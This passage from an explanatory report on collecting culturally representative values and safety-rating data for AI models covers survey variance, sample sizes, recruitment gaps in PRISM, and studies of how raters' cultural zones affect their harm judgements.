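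Half of all the people in the two countries agree, so the total variance is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Inside each country it is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. The remainder comes from the gap between the countries, whose averages each lie 0.1 from the overall average, and 0.1 squared is 0.01:

total (0.25) = within countries (0.24) + between countries (0.01)

Only 4 percent of the variance therefore lies between the countries. Their majorities disagree, but a chatbot that gave every user the national majority's answer would misstate the views of four in ten users.

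Real gaps can be much wider. *Africans strongly support women's autonomy in marriage and reproductive decisions* (Twum, Govender and Asunka, 2025) reports on 50,961 face-to-face interviews that Afrobarometer, a survey network, conducted in 38 African countries in 2024 and 2025. Interviewers asked whether women should decide for themselves when to have children and how many. Agreement ranged from 27 percent in Mali to 87 percent in Seychelles. Yet if we apply the same calculation to the 38 national percentages, weighting every country equally, only about 14 percent of the variance is between countries. Even if we compare only Mali and Seychelles, nearly two-thirds of the variance is within the two countries.

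The survey also shows that a single national answer would hide large differences of opinion within a country. In Nigeria, 47 percent agreed and 44 percent disagreed, so there was no majority view to record. In Morocco, 39 percent agreed, 30 percent disagreed and 31 percent took no position. In Senegal, only 29 percent thought women should decide about children, but 69 percent thought girls and women should decide whether and when to marry, so a label such as "traditional on gender" would fit only the answers about children.

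Grouping neighbouring countries together does not help much. Afrobarometer's *Views on SRHR present a mixed picture in 7 Ouagadougou Partnership countries* (2026) reports that, in part of French-speaking West Africa, support for women's freedom to decide about marriage ranges from 35 percent in Mali to 86 percent in Togo.

Every country also has internal divisions, such as sex and schooling. Across the continent, 69 percent of women and 55 percent of men said women should decide about children, as did 66 percent of people with secondary schooling and 44 percent of those with no formal schooling. But sex also predicts the answer poorly. With equal numbers of men and women, the 14-point gap accounts for only about 2 percent of the variance, and the rest is disagreement among women and among men.

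### The dispute over national culture

Psychologists have argued for years about what such figures imply. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared how people rank general values such as independence, security and obedience, using three sets of surveys, the largest covering 84,887 people in 62 countries. They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most, and argue that the differences lie mostly among individuals within countries. Only values to do with conformity appeared to be shared within cultures and to differ between them. On this view, a dataset of "Kenyan values" mostly records values that people share across countries, plus personal differences among the particular Kenyans surveyed.

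Akaliyski, Welzel and colleagues (2021) argue instead that culture is a property of groups, so variation among individuals is the wrong thing to measure. In *On “Nationology”*, they compare a nation to a gravitational field that draws its members towards a common centre. When they averaged World Values Survey answers by town or region, differences between nations accounted for most of the remaining variation. Ethnic, linguistic and religious groupings explained almost nothing more.

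Both findings can be true of the same people, as the two imaginary countries show. Suppose pollsters average the answers of 100 people in every town in each country. If towns in the same country differ only by chance, personal disagreements largely cancel out, and the variance among a country's towns falls from 0.24 to 0.0024. The gap between the countries still contributes 0.01, so the countries' share of the variance rises from 4 percent to 81 percent.

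Asking more questions has a similar effect. In the 40–60 example, a guess at a person's country from one answer will be right 60 percent of the time. With 25 unrelated questions that each have the same gap, guessing the country whose typical answers the person gives more often will be right about 85 percent of the time, and with 101 questions about 98 percent. Accuracy improves more slowly in practice because real answers are related, but people's answers to a long questionnaire can still reveal where they come from when each question separates countries badly.

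*Comparative Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues, 2024), whose co-authors include Akaliyski and Welzel, treats comparing societies and comparing individuals as different tasks with different principles. That seems the right way to settle the dispute. A developer choosing the countries in which to collect data is comparing societies, and national averages are useful for that. Answering a user involves one person, and her country is weak evidence of what she thinks on any single question.

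### Ethnic groups, regions and religions

Nations are imperfect units, but the best evidence from Africa indicates that they group people by values better than older ethnic identities do, even though colonial borders cut through many peoples. Minkov, Kaasa and Welzel (2021), in *Economic Development and Modernization in Africa Homogenize National Cultures*, used Afrobarometer data to compare the views of 85 ethnolinguistic groups in 25 countries on gender equality, homosexuality, foreigners, authority and religion. When a program clustered the groups by similarity, no cluster crossed a national border. Yoruba people in Benin resembled other Beninese more than they resembled Yoruba people in Nigeria, and the Ewe of Ghana and Togo likewise resembled their compatriots more than each other.

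A team should therefore not use Nigerian Yoruba raters in place of Beninese ones. The result does not show that the members of an ethnic group agree, because the clustering compared only group averages. Groups within a country also tended to differ more in poorer and more agricultural countries. Some of the researchers also defend nations as cultural units, so an independent replication would be useful.

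Regions within India differ a great deal. In *Beyond western, educated, industrial, rich, and democratic (WEIRD) psychology*, Muthukrishna, Bell and colleagues (2020) adapted a measure that biologists use to tell how genetically separate two populations are. They treated survey questions like genes and answers like variants of a gene. For each question, they compared the variation between two groups with the total variation, then averaged the results over many questions. A score of 0 means that the groups give the same mix of answers, and 1 means that everyone within each group agrees but the two groups give different answers. The measure compares the whole spread of answers, so it can distinguish a country of moderates from one split between two extremes, even if both have the same average.

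The researchers then compared regions inside four large populations, using surveys from 2005 to 2014. The average distance between regions was 0.11 in India, 0.09 in the European Union, 0.05 in China and 0.01 in the United States. The distance between India as a whole and the United States was 0.093, less than the average distance between two Indian regions. Some regional samples had little more than 100 people, but chance differences in samples of that size would add only about 0.01. Treating Indian raters as a single group therefore hides more regional variation than treating American raters as one.

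*Cultural similarity among coreligionists within and between countries* (White, Muthukrishna and Norenzayan, 2021) applied the same measure to 243,118 people in 88 countries. It found that people of the same faith and similar devotion were more alike than others, both within countries and across them, even when questions about religion were excluded. Nationality, however, predicted similarity more strongly than religion did. Religious groups also differed in how closely they resembled non-religious people. According to LSE's *Religion binds people culturally across geographic borders*, Christians, Jews and Buddhists resembled them in many respects, while Hindus and Druze were much less similar to them.

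How much countries differ also depends on the topic. *Religion and global cultural diversity* reports that the importance people attach to religion varies five to ten times more across countries than the importance they attach to family, politics or work. A team collecting advice about prayer therefore needs to cover many more places than one collecting advice about caring for elderly parents.

Within a country, the most religious people can be more tolerant than others on some questions, which developers may not expect. Afrobarometer's *In mostly Christian Namibia, same-sex rights face barriers* finds that 42 percent of the most religious Namibians would dislike having homosexual neighbours, compared with 50 percent of believers who do not practise and 54 percent of atheists. The figure for atheists is uncertain because 97 percent of Namibians call themselves Christian, so the sample can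 include few atheists. The most religious were also as likely as anyone else to reject a gay friend or relative. A form that asked only for a rater's religion would miss the difference between practising and non-practising Christians.

### Education, income and faith in Europe

Most studies of whose values AI models share compare countries only. Wightman, Bied and De Bie (2026), in *People Are Not Just Their Countries*, compared people as well. They used the European Social Survey, which interviewed 50,116 people in 29 European countries and Israel in 2023 and 2024. They put 47 of its questions about values and opinions to ten models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and DeepSeek, 20 times each, and took every model's most frequent answer. For each question, they then scored how close a person was to a model:

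score = 1 − (distance between the two answers ÷ number of possible answers)

If a person chooses 2 on a five-point scale and the model chooses 4, the score is 1 − 2/5 = 0.6. A person's overall score is the average over the questions that all the models answered. The models' average scores ranged from 0.58 to 0.75, and richer, better-educated and less religious people tended to score higher. The largest gaps, averaged over the ten models, were between countries:

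| Comparison | Gap in average score |
|---|---|
| Sweden and Bulgaria | 0.090 |
| Protestants and the lowest-scoring faiths (Muslims and Eastern Orthodox) | 0.051 |
| People most and least comfortable on their household income | 0.039 |
| Women and men | 0.010 |

These gaps are modest. The one between Sweden and Bulgaria is less than half a point on a five-point scale. People on farms and in the countryside matched the models better than city dwellers did, so not all the gaps fit the stereotype that models give answers like those of city graduates.

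The researchers tried to predict each person's score from country alone, from 15 personal characteristics such as education, income, occupation and religion, and from both together. For most models, country alone explained 15 to 22 percent of the variance, at least as much as the 15 characteristics combined. Using both explained 28 to 43 percent, so a dataset that recorded only nationality, or only education and religion, would miss much of the pattern. Reweighting the samples to give every country a similar mix of people barely reduced the national gaps, which suggests that countries do not differ just because some have more graduates or more religious people.

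The study also helps explain the dispute about national culture. When the researchers kept only 21 questions about general values, like those Schwartz developed, country explained much less for most models. The full list also included opinions on practical and political matters, which depend more on a country's politics and media. Researchers are therefore more likely to agree with Fischer and Schwartz if they measure abstract values than if they measure opinions about policy, where country matters more.

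Even the best predictions left more than half of the variance unexplained. Some of that variance is noise, but much of it is presumably ordinary difference between people in the same categories. The scores also measure how far each person is from a model, not from other people, so two people with equal scores may disagree with each other.

The figures apply only to Europe and Israel. Most Muslims in the sample live as minorities, so they are a poor guide to Muslims in Indonesia or Senegal. Values may also vary with schooling differently in Nigeria than in Belgium. But the same three-way comparison would work anywhere with suitable survey data.

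### Who may speak for a country or a faith

Developers who cannot afford surveys often consult representatives, such as a ministry, a professor or a religious council. In Namibia, the values they recorded would depend heavily on whom they consulted. In June 2024 the High Court decriminalised sex between men, ruling that the moral views of part of the community, even a majority, do not justify making an act criminal. That October the president signed a marriage law that excludes same-sex couples. In Afrobarometer's survey, 51 percent of Namibians would like or not mind having gay neighbours, but 64 percent opposed equal rights for people attracted to their own sex. The judges, the president and the public could each claim to express Namibian values. Some of those values also have foreign origins, since colonial missionaries and, more recently, American evangelical churches have encouraged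 hostility to homosexuality in Africa.

Representatives also have their own interests. Sarah Jilani, in the magazine ArtReview, contrasts two Nigerians, a subsistence fisherman in the Niger Delta and a Lagos property tycoon (*The Trap of Catchalls*). Only the tycoon is likely to know someone at a technology company, and the two would give a chatbot very different views on land or oil. People outsiders pick as representatives may also dislike the role. One of Radiya-Dixit and Christin's interviewees, an Ethiopian in Europe, wanted people to treat him as an expert in his field rather than as a delegate from the Global South.

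The problem is sharpest when a state sponsors a model and declares the model's values. Qatar's Fanar and Saudi Arabia's Humain are state-backed projects that present Arab and Islamic culture as part of what their models offer. Declaring values lets users know roughly what to expect, whereas many American models leave their assumptions unstated. But the declared values are the sponsor's choice and may differ from what Qataris or Saudis think. "Islamic values" is also too broad a term to settle most of the choices. Schools of Islamic law disagree about divorce and inheritance, Sunni and Shia Muslims follow different authorities, and many Arabic speakers are Christians or have no religion. White and colleagues found that nation predicts values better than religion does, which is another reason to doubt that a Gulf state's version would suit Muslims in Dakar or Jakarta.

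Anyone assessing a model of this kind should ask who chose its religious sources, which schools they belong to, and whether people who disagreed with the official position could take part. The same questions apply to a company that hires one imam as a consultant. A scholar can explain accurately what a school of law teaches about contraception, and a survey can estimate how many believers follow that teaching, but neither the scholar's knowledge nor the survey entitles the scholar to speak for the women who have to live by it. A dataset should therefore record whether each entry reports doctrine, public opinion or the contributor's own view.

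### A procedure for choosing groups

No list of groups suits every purpose, so it makes sense to start with how the model will be used. Suppose the family-planning chatbot will serve clinics in Nigeria. The team should write down where values could change its answers, such as whether to suggest that a woman talk to her husband before choosing a contraceptive, or how to discuss contraception with an unmarried teenager. For a chatbot that helps shopkeepers with bookkeeping, the list of such points would be much shorter, and the team might need hardly any groups.

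The next step is to list the divisions that might change those answers. Afrobarometer's results suggest sex and schooling, the Indian findings suggest region, and the Namibian findings suggest how often people practise their religion as well as which one they profess. Nurses and patients will know of divisions that no international survey records, such as the one between first and later wives in polygamous marriages. The team can drop any division that would not change an answer, even if it is important in national politics.

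The team should then test the list on a pilot group, using questions the chatbot will face rather than general questions about values. It can adapt Wightman and colleagues' comparison by predicting people's answers from region alone, from their other characteristics alone, and from both, then checking the predictions against the answers of people it held back. If region doesn't improve the predictions once schooling and religion are known, the team can merge regions and spend the money elsewhere. It should repeat the test for each topic, because a division that matters for contraception may not matter for diet.

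Explained variance understates how much small groups differ from everyone else. Suppose a minority makes up 2 percent of the population, and 90 percent of its members accept a statement that only 40 percent of everyone else accepts. That 50-point gap accounts for about 2 percent of the total variance, roughly the same as the 14-point gap between African men and women. A team that kept only the divisions that explain the most variance would leave out the minority. It should also consider the size of each gap and the harm a wrong answer could do, and include some small groups on those grounds alone.

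The pilot may show that none of the divisions predicts people's answers well. In that case, people disagree mainly as individuals, and finer categories will not help. The team does better to gather a range of answers within each group and store each person's answer separately, with the characteristics that person agreed to share. Later users can then regroup the data if the first categories turn out to be wrong.

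## Recruiting people: sample sizes, groups and what an unbalanced pool misses

Once the family-planning team has chosen its groups, it has to recruit people for each one. A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't make up for leaving out people the team's recruitment method can't reach.

### How many people to ask

Suppose the team wants to know what share of Nigerians think a woman should decide for herself how many children to have. If it interviews a random sample, the margin of error is:

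margin = 1.96 × √(deff × p(1 − p) / n)

- n is the number of people interviewed.
- p is the share who agree. The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is 0.5, so surveyors use 0.5 when they don't know the answer in advance.
- deff, the design effect, is the factor by which the way of sampling inflates the variance, compared with picking people one by one from the whole population.
- 1.96 sets the confidence level at 95 percent. If the team repeated the survey many times, about 95 percent of the results would be within the margin of the true share.

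The size of the population does not appear, so 1,200 interviews are about as precise in Nigeria as in the Gambia.

The design effect (deff) rises mainly because interviews are clustered. To limit costs, Afrobarometer interviews eight people in each place it selects (*Sampling principles and weighting*). Neighbours tend to think alike, so an eighth interview in one village adds less information than a first interview in another. For clusters of m people, deff is roughly 1 + (m − 1) × r, where r runs from 0 (neighbours are no more alike than strangers) to 1 (neighbours all give the same answer). With eight people per place and r = 1/7, deff is 2, and 1,200 interviews are as precise as 600 independent ones.

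Nigeria has six geopolitical zones. If the team treats each as a stratum, a subgroup with its own quota, and divides 1,200 interviews equally, the margins look like this:

| Sample | Margin with deff = 1 | Margin with deff = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,200 people nationwide | ±2.8 points | ±4.0 points |
| 200 people in one zone | ±6.9 points | ±9.8 points |

For ±3 points in a single zone with deff = 2, the team would need 1.96² × 2 × 0.25 / 0.03², or about 2,134 people. For all six zones, it would need about 12,800. Comparing zones is harder, because the margin on a difference between two equal samples is √2 times the margin on each. At ±9.8 points per zone, two zones would have to differ by about 14 points, as much as African women and men differ on this question, for the difference to be reliably detectable.

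A design effect of 2 is realistic. Pew Research Center's *Country-Specific Methodology* (2025) gives 1.90 for its face-to-face survey in Nigeria, 2.23 for Indonesia, 2.44 for Kenya and 3.20 for India. The 3,545 interviews in India were therefore about as precise as 1,100 independent ones. Some published margins of error leave out the design effect. Afrobarometer's *Nigeria Round 9 summary of results* gives ±2.5 points for 1,600 interviews, which matches the formula with a design effect of 1. With Pew's design effect for Nigeria, the margin would be ±3.4 points.

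Surveys need large samples to produce local results. The Center for Insights in Survey Research's *Public Opinion Survey of Four Nigerian States* (2019) used 6,477 interviews to cover four of Nigeria's 36 states. PMA, a survey programme on family planning, calculated that it would need 2,219 women in Kaduna state alone to estimate the use of modern contraception within 3 percentage points. It expected 19.4 percent of women to be using it and assumed a design effect of 3, which gave about 2,000 interviews. It then raised that number to allow for 10 percent of women not responding.

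Small minorities need extra interviews. A group that makes up 2 percent of the population would supply about 24 of 1,200 people, with a margin of ±20 points even without clustering. If the team recruits 400 members of the group alongside 1,200 other people, that margin falls to ±4.9 points. For national figures, the team must then give each minority answer a weight of 0.08 and every other answer a weight of about 1.31, so that the group counts for 2 percent again. The unequal weights raise the design effect to about 1.28, so the 1,600 interviews are only as precise nationally as 1,250 equally weighted interviews. The extra 400 interviews are worth paying for only if the team needs to know what the minority thinks. Pew similarly added interviews in majority-Muslim subdistricts in India, then weighted the results to match the country.

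### Face to face, by phone or online

The formula assumes that everyone in the population had a known chance of selection. Suppose 80 percent of adults have phones and half of them agree with a statement, but only 30 percent of those without phones do. The true figure is 46 percent, but a phone survey will tend towards 50 percent, however many people it includes. With 12,000 interviews, the margin of error is ±0.9 points, but the estimate is still about 4 points too high.

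Face-to-face surveys come closest to meeting the assumption. Afrobarometer divides a country by region and by urban or rural location, then randomly picks places, starting points, households and one adult in each household, alternating between men and women. According to Afrobarometer's *Surveys and methods*, teams of four interviewers and a supervisor travel to each place, and each interview takes about an hour in a language the person chooses. Afrobarometer (2023) contrasts this with surveys that cover only cities or rely on online volunteers.

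Even these surveys miss people. Afrobarometer leaves out students in dormitories, hospital patients, prisoners and sometimes residents of conflict areas. In Nigeria, Pew Research Center excluded Adamawa, Borno, Yobe and disputed parts of Taraba for security reasons. These are four of the six north-eastern states, so a north-eastern quota filled this way would come mostly from the other two, Bauchi and Gombe. Pew offered interviews in English, Hausa, Igbo and Yoruba, which excludes Nigerians who speak none of the four. In India, it used twelve languages but left out Nagaland, Mizoram and Meghalaya, three states with Christian majorities. The list of areas that Nigeria's statistics bureau used for a Chatham House survey is based on the 2006 census, so it may underrepresent places that have grown since.

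Phone surveys are cheaper than in-person ones. *Survey Mode Effects on Financial and Livelihood Outcomes* (Collins, Glazerman and Wuyts, 2025), a set of slides on an experiment in Uganda, puts the cost of an in-person interview at about three times that of a phone interview. *Six Years of High-Frequency Phone Surveys* (Gourlay, Ambel and colleagues, 2026), which reviews the World Bank's experience in sub-Saharan Africa, also reports much lower unit costs when phone surveys supplement in-person ones. But people may answer differently by phone. *The Effect of Survey Mode on Data Quality* (Markhof, Wollburg and colleagues), which reports an experiment in rural Nigeria, found consistent differences between phone and in-person answers across 20 measures of health, work, wellbeing and food security. Answers about contraception or faith could differ more, especially if relatives are listening. A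 reasonable compromise is to recruit a random sample in person and phone the same people later, since the team then knows who has dropped out.

AI researchers mostly use online panels, whose members sign up to do paid tasks. These are quick and convenient, but they reach little of the Global South. Prolific, a panel popular with researchers, says that most of its participants live in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies. Its list of supported countries includes Brazil, Chile and Mexico but no African country. A second list, of countries with "small participant populations", includes India, Indonesia, Kenya and Egypt but not Nigeria.

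A shortage of participants can prevent evaluation in some countries. For *PLURAL*, Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026) trained models on preference data generated from national values surveys and wanted people in five countries to judge the results. They recruited 176 evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan, but Prolific had too few participants in Malaysia and Zimbabwe, so nobody from those two countries judged the models adapted to them. Because representative groups are hard to recruit on a small scale, the researchers asked evaluators which reply was more typical of their country's values rather than which they preferred. That is a sensible precaution, but evaluators may be wrong about what other people in their country think.

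Weighting can correct some imbalances. If a panel has too few women, each woman's answer can count for more. But weighting can't represent a group with no members in the sample. And a farmer's daughter who does English-language tasks on a laptop may differ from other farmers' daughters in ways the weights don't correct for.

### PRISM's 75 countries

PRISM is the best-known attempt to collect preference data from around the world, and its records are detailed enough to show how widely an online panel can recruit. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people through Prolific. Participants described themselves and their values, then talked to AI models about subjects they chose, including controversial ones. Up to four models answered each opening message, and participants scored each answer from "terrible" to "perfect". The study collected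 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

The participants were born in 75 countries, an average of 20 per country. Even a random sample of 20 people has a margin of error of ±22 percentage points. Most countries have far fewer than 20 participants, because people born in the United States and Britain make up 42 percent of the total. Without those two countries, the average is about 12, and 23 countries have one participant each.

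| Country | Participants born there | Participants living there |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 338 | 386 |
| United Kingdom | 292 | 340 |
| South Africa | 91 | 86 |
| Mexico | 69 | 67 |
| Nigeria | 19 | 0 |
| India | 9 | 0 |
| Indonesia | 3 | 0 |
| Brazil, Kenya and Malaysia | 1 each | 0 |

Almost 65 percent of the participants were white. Islam and Hinduism have more than three billion followers between them, but only 31 participants were Muslim and five were Hindu.

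Much of this follows from how participants were recruited. Prolific offered samples matched to the census only for the United States and Britain, and Kirk and colleagues used one from each country, each with at least 300 people. Elsewhere they set quotas to stop the biggest national panels from dominating. But they required fluent English and looked for people who still lived in the country where they were born. All 6,584 eligible workers in Africa were in South Africa. The task did not work on mobile phones, which excluded anyone who goes online only by phone. Participants were paid £9 an hour, about £14,850 in total or roughly £10 each, so money alone does not explain why so few came from poorer countries.

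PRISM's regional labels can mislead because some groups come mostly from one country. In the ranking of models by participants' preferences, Mistral-7b was seven places higher among Africans than overall. But 91 of the 118 Africans were born in South Africa, so this result mostly reflects the preferences of English-speaking South Africans with computers. Likewise, 94 percent of the "Middle East" group came from Israel.

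PRISM also shows what an unbalanced pool misses. The researchers repeatedly drew small groups from the American sample, found each group's favourite model and calculated how well it would suit everyone else. Groups of 10 or 20 chose a poor model more often than groups of 100 did. Groups of 100 men chose models that suited the American sample less well than those chosen by mixed groups of the same size. Groups of 100 white people did at least as well as mixed groups for the population as a whole, but their choices left non-white participants worse off, which average satisfaction alone would not reveal.

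Even the most popular model was the top choice in only 45 percent of the American conversations where it was one of the four offered. Better sampling would not remove this disagreement about which model is best.

PRISM is still an improvement on earlier feedback data. In an early feedback study by Anthropic, the 28 people who supplied most of the ratings all lived in the United States. PRISM links each score to a profile of the person who gave it, so later users can see who is missing and reweight or discard parts of the data. Community Alignment, a newer dataset, goes further, with national samples from five countries.

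### Whether culture changes what raters call harmful

PRISM is mostly about which replies people like, but developers also recruit raters to label harmful content, and they usually look for variety in age, gender and ethnicity. In *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) used existing data to test whether those traits already capture the differences between cultures. If they did, recruiting in more countries would add little. The researchers searched 1,062 records and found only eight datasets that included both the raters' demographic traits and some indication of where they came from.

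They assigned each rater to a cultural zone, one of the coloured areas on the Inglehart-Welzel map, according to the rater's country. They then fitted multilevel models, which separate the effects of the person from those of the thing the person is judging. For ratings on a scale, the full model is:

R_ij = b₀ + D_i + C_i + u_i + v_j + e_ij

R_ij is the rating that rater i gave item j, and b₀ is the overall average. D_i is the combined effect of the rater's age, gender and, where known, ethnicity, and C_i is the effect of the cultural zone. The term u_i is the rater's own tendency to be strict or lenient, v_j is the item's own severity, and e_ij is whatever remains. For yes-or-no ratings, the researchers used the logistic version of this model.

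The test compares the model with and without the zone, C_i. If adding the zone improves the fit more than chance would, the zone contains information that demographic traits do not. The variance of u_i should also fall, because the zone explains some of the variation previously attributed to personal strictness.

| Dataset | What raters judged | Raters | Where they came from | Fall in rater variance after adding zone |
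|---|---|---|---|---|
| CulturalFrames | Stereotypes in generated images | 379 | Born in 10 countries | 18.5%* |
| DICES-990 | Safety of chatbot conversations | 119 | United States and India | 6.5%* |
| D3 | Offensiveness of text | 4,309 | Residents of 21 countries | 4.8%* |
| Severity | How upsetting harmful topics are | 1,416 | Residents of 8 countries | 3.2%* |
| NLPositionality | Hate speech | 505 | 16 countries, but 97% of raters in one zone | 2.1% |
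| CREHate | Hate speech | 1,039 | Australia, Britain, Singapore, South Africa, United States | 1.1%* |
| PRISM | Safety of chatbot replies | 1,303 | Born in 69 countries | 1.1%* |
| DIVE | Safety of generated images | 636 | Britain and the United States, born in 50 countries | None |

*The zone significantly improved the fit.

Cultural zone improved the predictions in six of the eight datasets, so its influence is real but small. After accounting for demographic traits, zone explained on average about 4.6 percent of the remaining variance in raters' strictness. Without the CulturalFrames dataset, the average falls to about 2.7 percent. Raters from each country in CulturalFrames judged a different set of images, which makes it hard to tell whether the raters were stricter or the images were more offensive.

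The meaning of "zone" also varies between datasets. In DICES-990 it only distinguishes Americans from Indians, so the result could reflect anything that differs between the two groups of raters. In DIVE, zone helped when the researchers used it without ethnicity, age and gender, but added nothing once they included those traits. Ethnicity may have carried much of the same information, since the raters were born all over the world but lived in Britain or the United States.

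The researchers also tested whether age, gender and ethnicity matter differently in different zones, for instance whether the gap between young and old is wider in one zone than in another. Only D3 showed this clearly. It is the largest dataset and the only one balanced by age and gender within each zone, so the other seven may have been too small or unbalanced to show the pattern. A team that wants to compare young and old Nigerians with young and old Indians has to recruit enough people from all four groups from the start.

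### Items that only one quadrant objects to

A small average effect could still matter if a few items divide people sharply. To find such items, Saakyan and colleagues grouped raters by the map's four quadrants and looked for items that a majority in exactly one quadrant would call unsafe. A pool without raters from that quadrant would label such an item safe.

One example from D3 is a comment that says "Disgusting!" and asks how many more decades the Roman Catholic Church will take to wise up. In the secular, self-expressive quadrant, none of 8 raters found it harmful. In the traditional, self-expressive quadrant, all 5 did. The score for this item takes three steps:

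1. Before counting votes, treat every possible share of objectors in a quadrant, from 0 to 1, as equally likely. After k of n raters object, the plausible values for that share follow a distribution called Beta(1 + k, 1 + n − k). That gives Beta(1, 9) for the secular quadrant and Beta(6, 1) for the traditional one.
2. For each quadrant, calculate the probability that more than half of its people would object. It is 0.5⁹, or about 0.002, for the secular quadrant and 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 0.984, for the traditional one.
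3. Multiply the probability that the traditional quadrant objects by the probability that the secular one does not: 0.984 × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.98.

With more quadrants, the last step also multiplies by the probability that each other quadrant does not object. A quadrant counts only if it has at least three votes that do not all come from one gender or age group (or, in DIVE and Severity, one ethnicity). An item is "culturally sensitive" if the score is above 0.5 for one quadrant.

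By this test, 13.9 percent of the usable items in DIVE were culturally sensitive, as were 13.1 percent in DICES-990, 11.1 percent in CREHate, 10.9 percent in D3 and 3.0 percent in Severity. NLPositionality had only nine usable items, one of them sensitive. The average is roughly 10 percent, but it falls to about 3 percent if the score must exceed 0.7 and to 0.4 percent if it must exceed 0.9.

Thirteen people can support a limited conclusion about the comment on the Church. They were recruited for a study rather than chosen at random, and five of them represented a whole quadrant of the world map. If they had been random members of their quadrants, it would be very likely that more than 60 percent of people in one quadrant object to the comment and fewer than 30 percent in the other do.

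The minimum of three votes allows much weaker cases. If two of three raters in one quadrant object and none of three in another does, the score is 0.64 and the item counts as sensitive, but it would not if one of those two raters had voted the other way. Suppose people in both quadrants have the same 30 percent chance of objecting. Chance alone would then make the item look sensitive about 17 percent of the time with three raters from each quadrant, and about 9 percent of the time with eight from each. With three raters from each, the stricter threshold of 0.7 cuts the rate to about 2 percent. Some of the 10 percent is therefore probably noise, and the 3 percent figure is safer to rely on.

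Noise doesn't explain all of these cases, though. If it did, two quadrants with similar coverage would be the only ones to object about equally often. In D3, raters from the traditional, security-minded quadrant were the only ones to object to 289 items, compared with 126 for the secular, self-expressive quadrant, although about the same number of items had enough votes from each. In DICES-990, 107 items were rated unsafe only by the Indian raters and 23 only by the Americans. Those Indian raters were part of a pool of 119 people who each gave over 400 ratings on average, so a few unusually strict individuals could affect many items. How much the dataset can show about Indians therefore depends on the number of Indian raters, not on the total of fifty thousand ratings.

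A second example shows how a quadrant's ratings can stand in for the views of people who were never asked. A post in CREHate congratulates Uganda on fighting homosexuality. Eleven of 15 raters in the secular, self-expressive quadrant found it harmful, compared with 1 of 5 in the secular, security-minded quadrant. None of the raters was Ugandan, because the dataset covers only five nationalities.

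The researchers say a narrow pool would misclassify such items as safe. This assumes that the objecting quadrant is right, which is debatable for the comment about the Church, where people disagree about what counts as harm and not just about how to spot it. The researchers acknowledge that always favouring the stricter group could produce needless refusals and censorship. Sensitive items should therefore go to people who can discuss why they disagree before a label is assigned.

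They recommend that developers recruit raters by quadrant as well as by age, gender and ethnicity, and analyse disagreements with multilevel models. If raters have not described their own culture, the researchers suggest using the country where each has lived longest or was born. In PRISM, country of birth predicted safety ratings slightly better than current residence did, perhaps because some people had moved recently. Quadrants are a useful minimum for a worldwide dataset because they reveal when half the map has no raters, but they are too coarse for choosing raters within the Global South. A developer could fill the whole quota for the traditional, security-minded quadrant with raters from Delhi, even though two Indian regions can differ as much as India does from the United States. The researchers also warn that countries in the same quadrant may have little in common.

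### Models in place of raters

Recruiting enough people for every item is expensive. To estimate the share of a group that objects to an item to within 10 percentage points, a developer needs about 96 independent raters from that group. For 1,000 items and four groups, that means 384,000 ratings, two and a half times as many as D3 contains. Many developers therefore ask a language model to judge content as if it were a person from a given group.

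Saakyan and colleagues tested this on 7,119 items from D3, CREHate and DICES-990. They fine-tuned two fairly small models, DeBERTa-Large and Gemma-3-4B, to predict whether each quadrant would find an item unsafe. They also gave GPT-5 Nano and Gemini-3 Flash descriptions of the four quadrants and asked them to answer as raters from each. They scored the predictions with F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that rises as a model finds more of the unsafe items and falls as it raises more false alarms. A program can get a high F1 without judging the items at all. If 60 percent of items are unsafe, always answering "unsafe" scores 0.75.

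The models beat that trivial program on DICES-990 and CREHate but not consistently on D3, the only one of the three datasets with raters from all four quadrants. On D3, they did no better than the program, and sometimes worse, for two quadrants: raters who combine secular values with a concern for security, and raters who combine traditional values with self-expression. The researchers conclude that models should not replace human raters. Their test supports this conclusion for the models they used, but they set both prompted models to low reasoning effort, and much stronger models are now available.

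The fine-tuned models were more useful for choosing which items people should look at. The researchers took 485 culturally sensitive items from D3 and 485 that every quadrant considered safe, and trained the same two models to tell them apart. Gemma reached an F1 of 0.72 and DeBERTa 0.71. Calling every item sensitive would have given an F1 of 0.67, so the improvement was modest, and only Gemma's was statistically significant. The test was also easier than real use, because half the items were sensitive instead of about one in ten. Models trained on D3 did not reliably find sensitive items in the other two datasets, so a developer with new material would first need human ratings of some of it.

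Given those limits, the family-planning team could have a few people from each of its groups rate every reply, then use a model to choose which replies need a larger panel. It should also add some replies at random, because a model that has learned little about Hausa-speaking women may miss the ones they would object to. A stronger model might predict their judgements well, but the team could check this only by asking some of the women.

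## Asking about values: survey questions and comparisons of answers

After finding Hausa-speaking women, the family-planning team has to decide what to ask them. It could read out a survey question, such as whether a wife should be free to use contraception without telling her husband. Or it could show each woman several replies a chatbot might give to a wife who wants to do this, and ask which is best. A woman who says no to the survey question may still choose the reply that helps the wife keep her secret, perhaps because she is thinking of her own sister.

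### What each method records

Researchers can count answers to a fixed survey question and compare them across places and years, and developers can turn the answers into synthetic training examples. But agreement with a general statement may not show what someone wants from a chatbot. Asking people to choose between a chatbot's replies addresses this directly, but people also choose replies for being clear, accurate or polite, not only for the values they express.

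*Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?* offers evidence on both weaknesses. More than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore completed a standard values questionnaire, then ranked the values that should guide a reply in particular situations. The questionnaire correctly predicted which of two values a person would rank higher about 53 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Some of the errors may come from the language model that sorted people's situational values into the questionnaire's categories. But priorities also changed with the subject. Conformity outweighed self-direction in questions about law and social justice, while self-direction had about three times the weight of conformity in questions about personal life choices.

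The researchers also examined written feedback from PRISM conversations about values or controversial subjects. Participants cited agreement with a reply's values as a reason for their choice in only 11.4 percent of this feedback, while they mentioned helpfulness in 55.7 percent and factual accuracy in 29.5 percent. People don't always state their reasons, so values probably influenced more than 11.4 percent of choices, but developers still can't assume that every choice expresses a preference about values.

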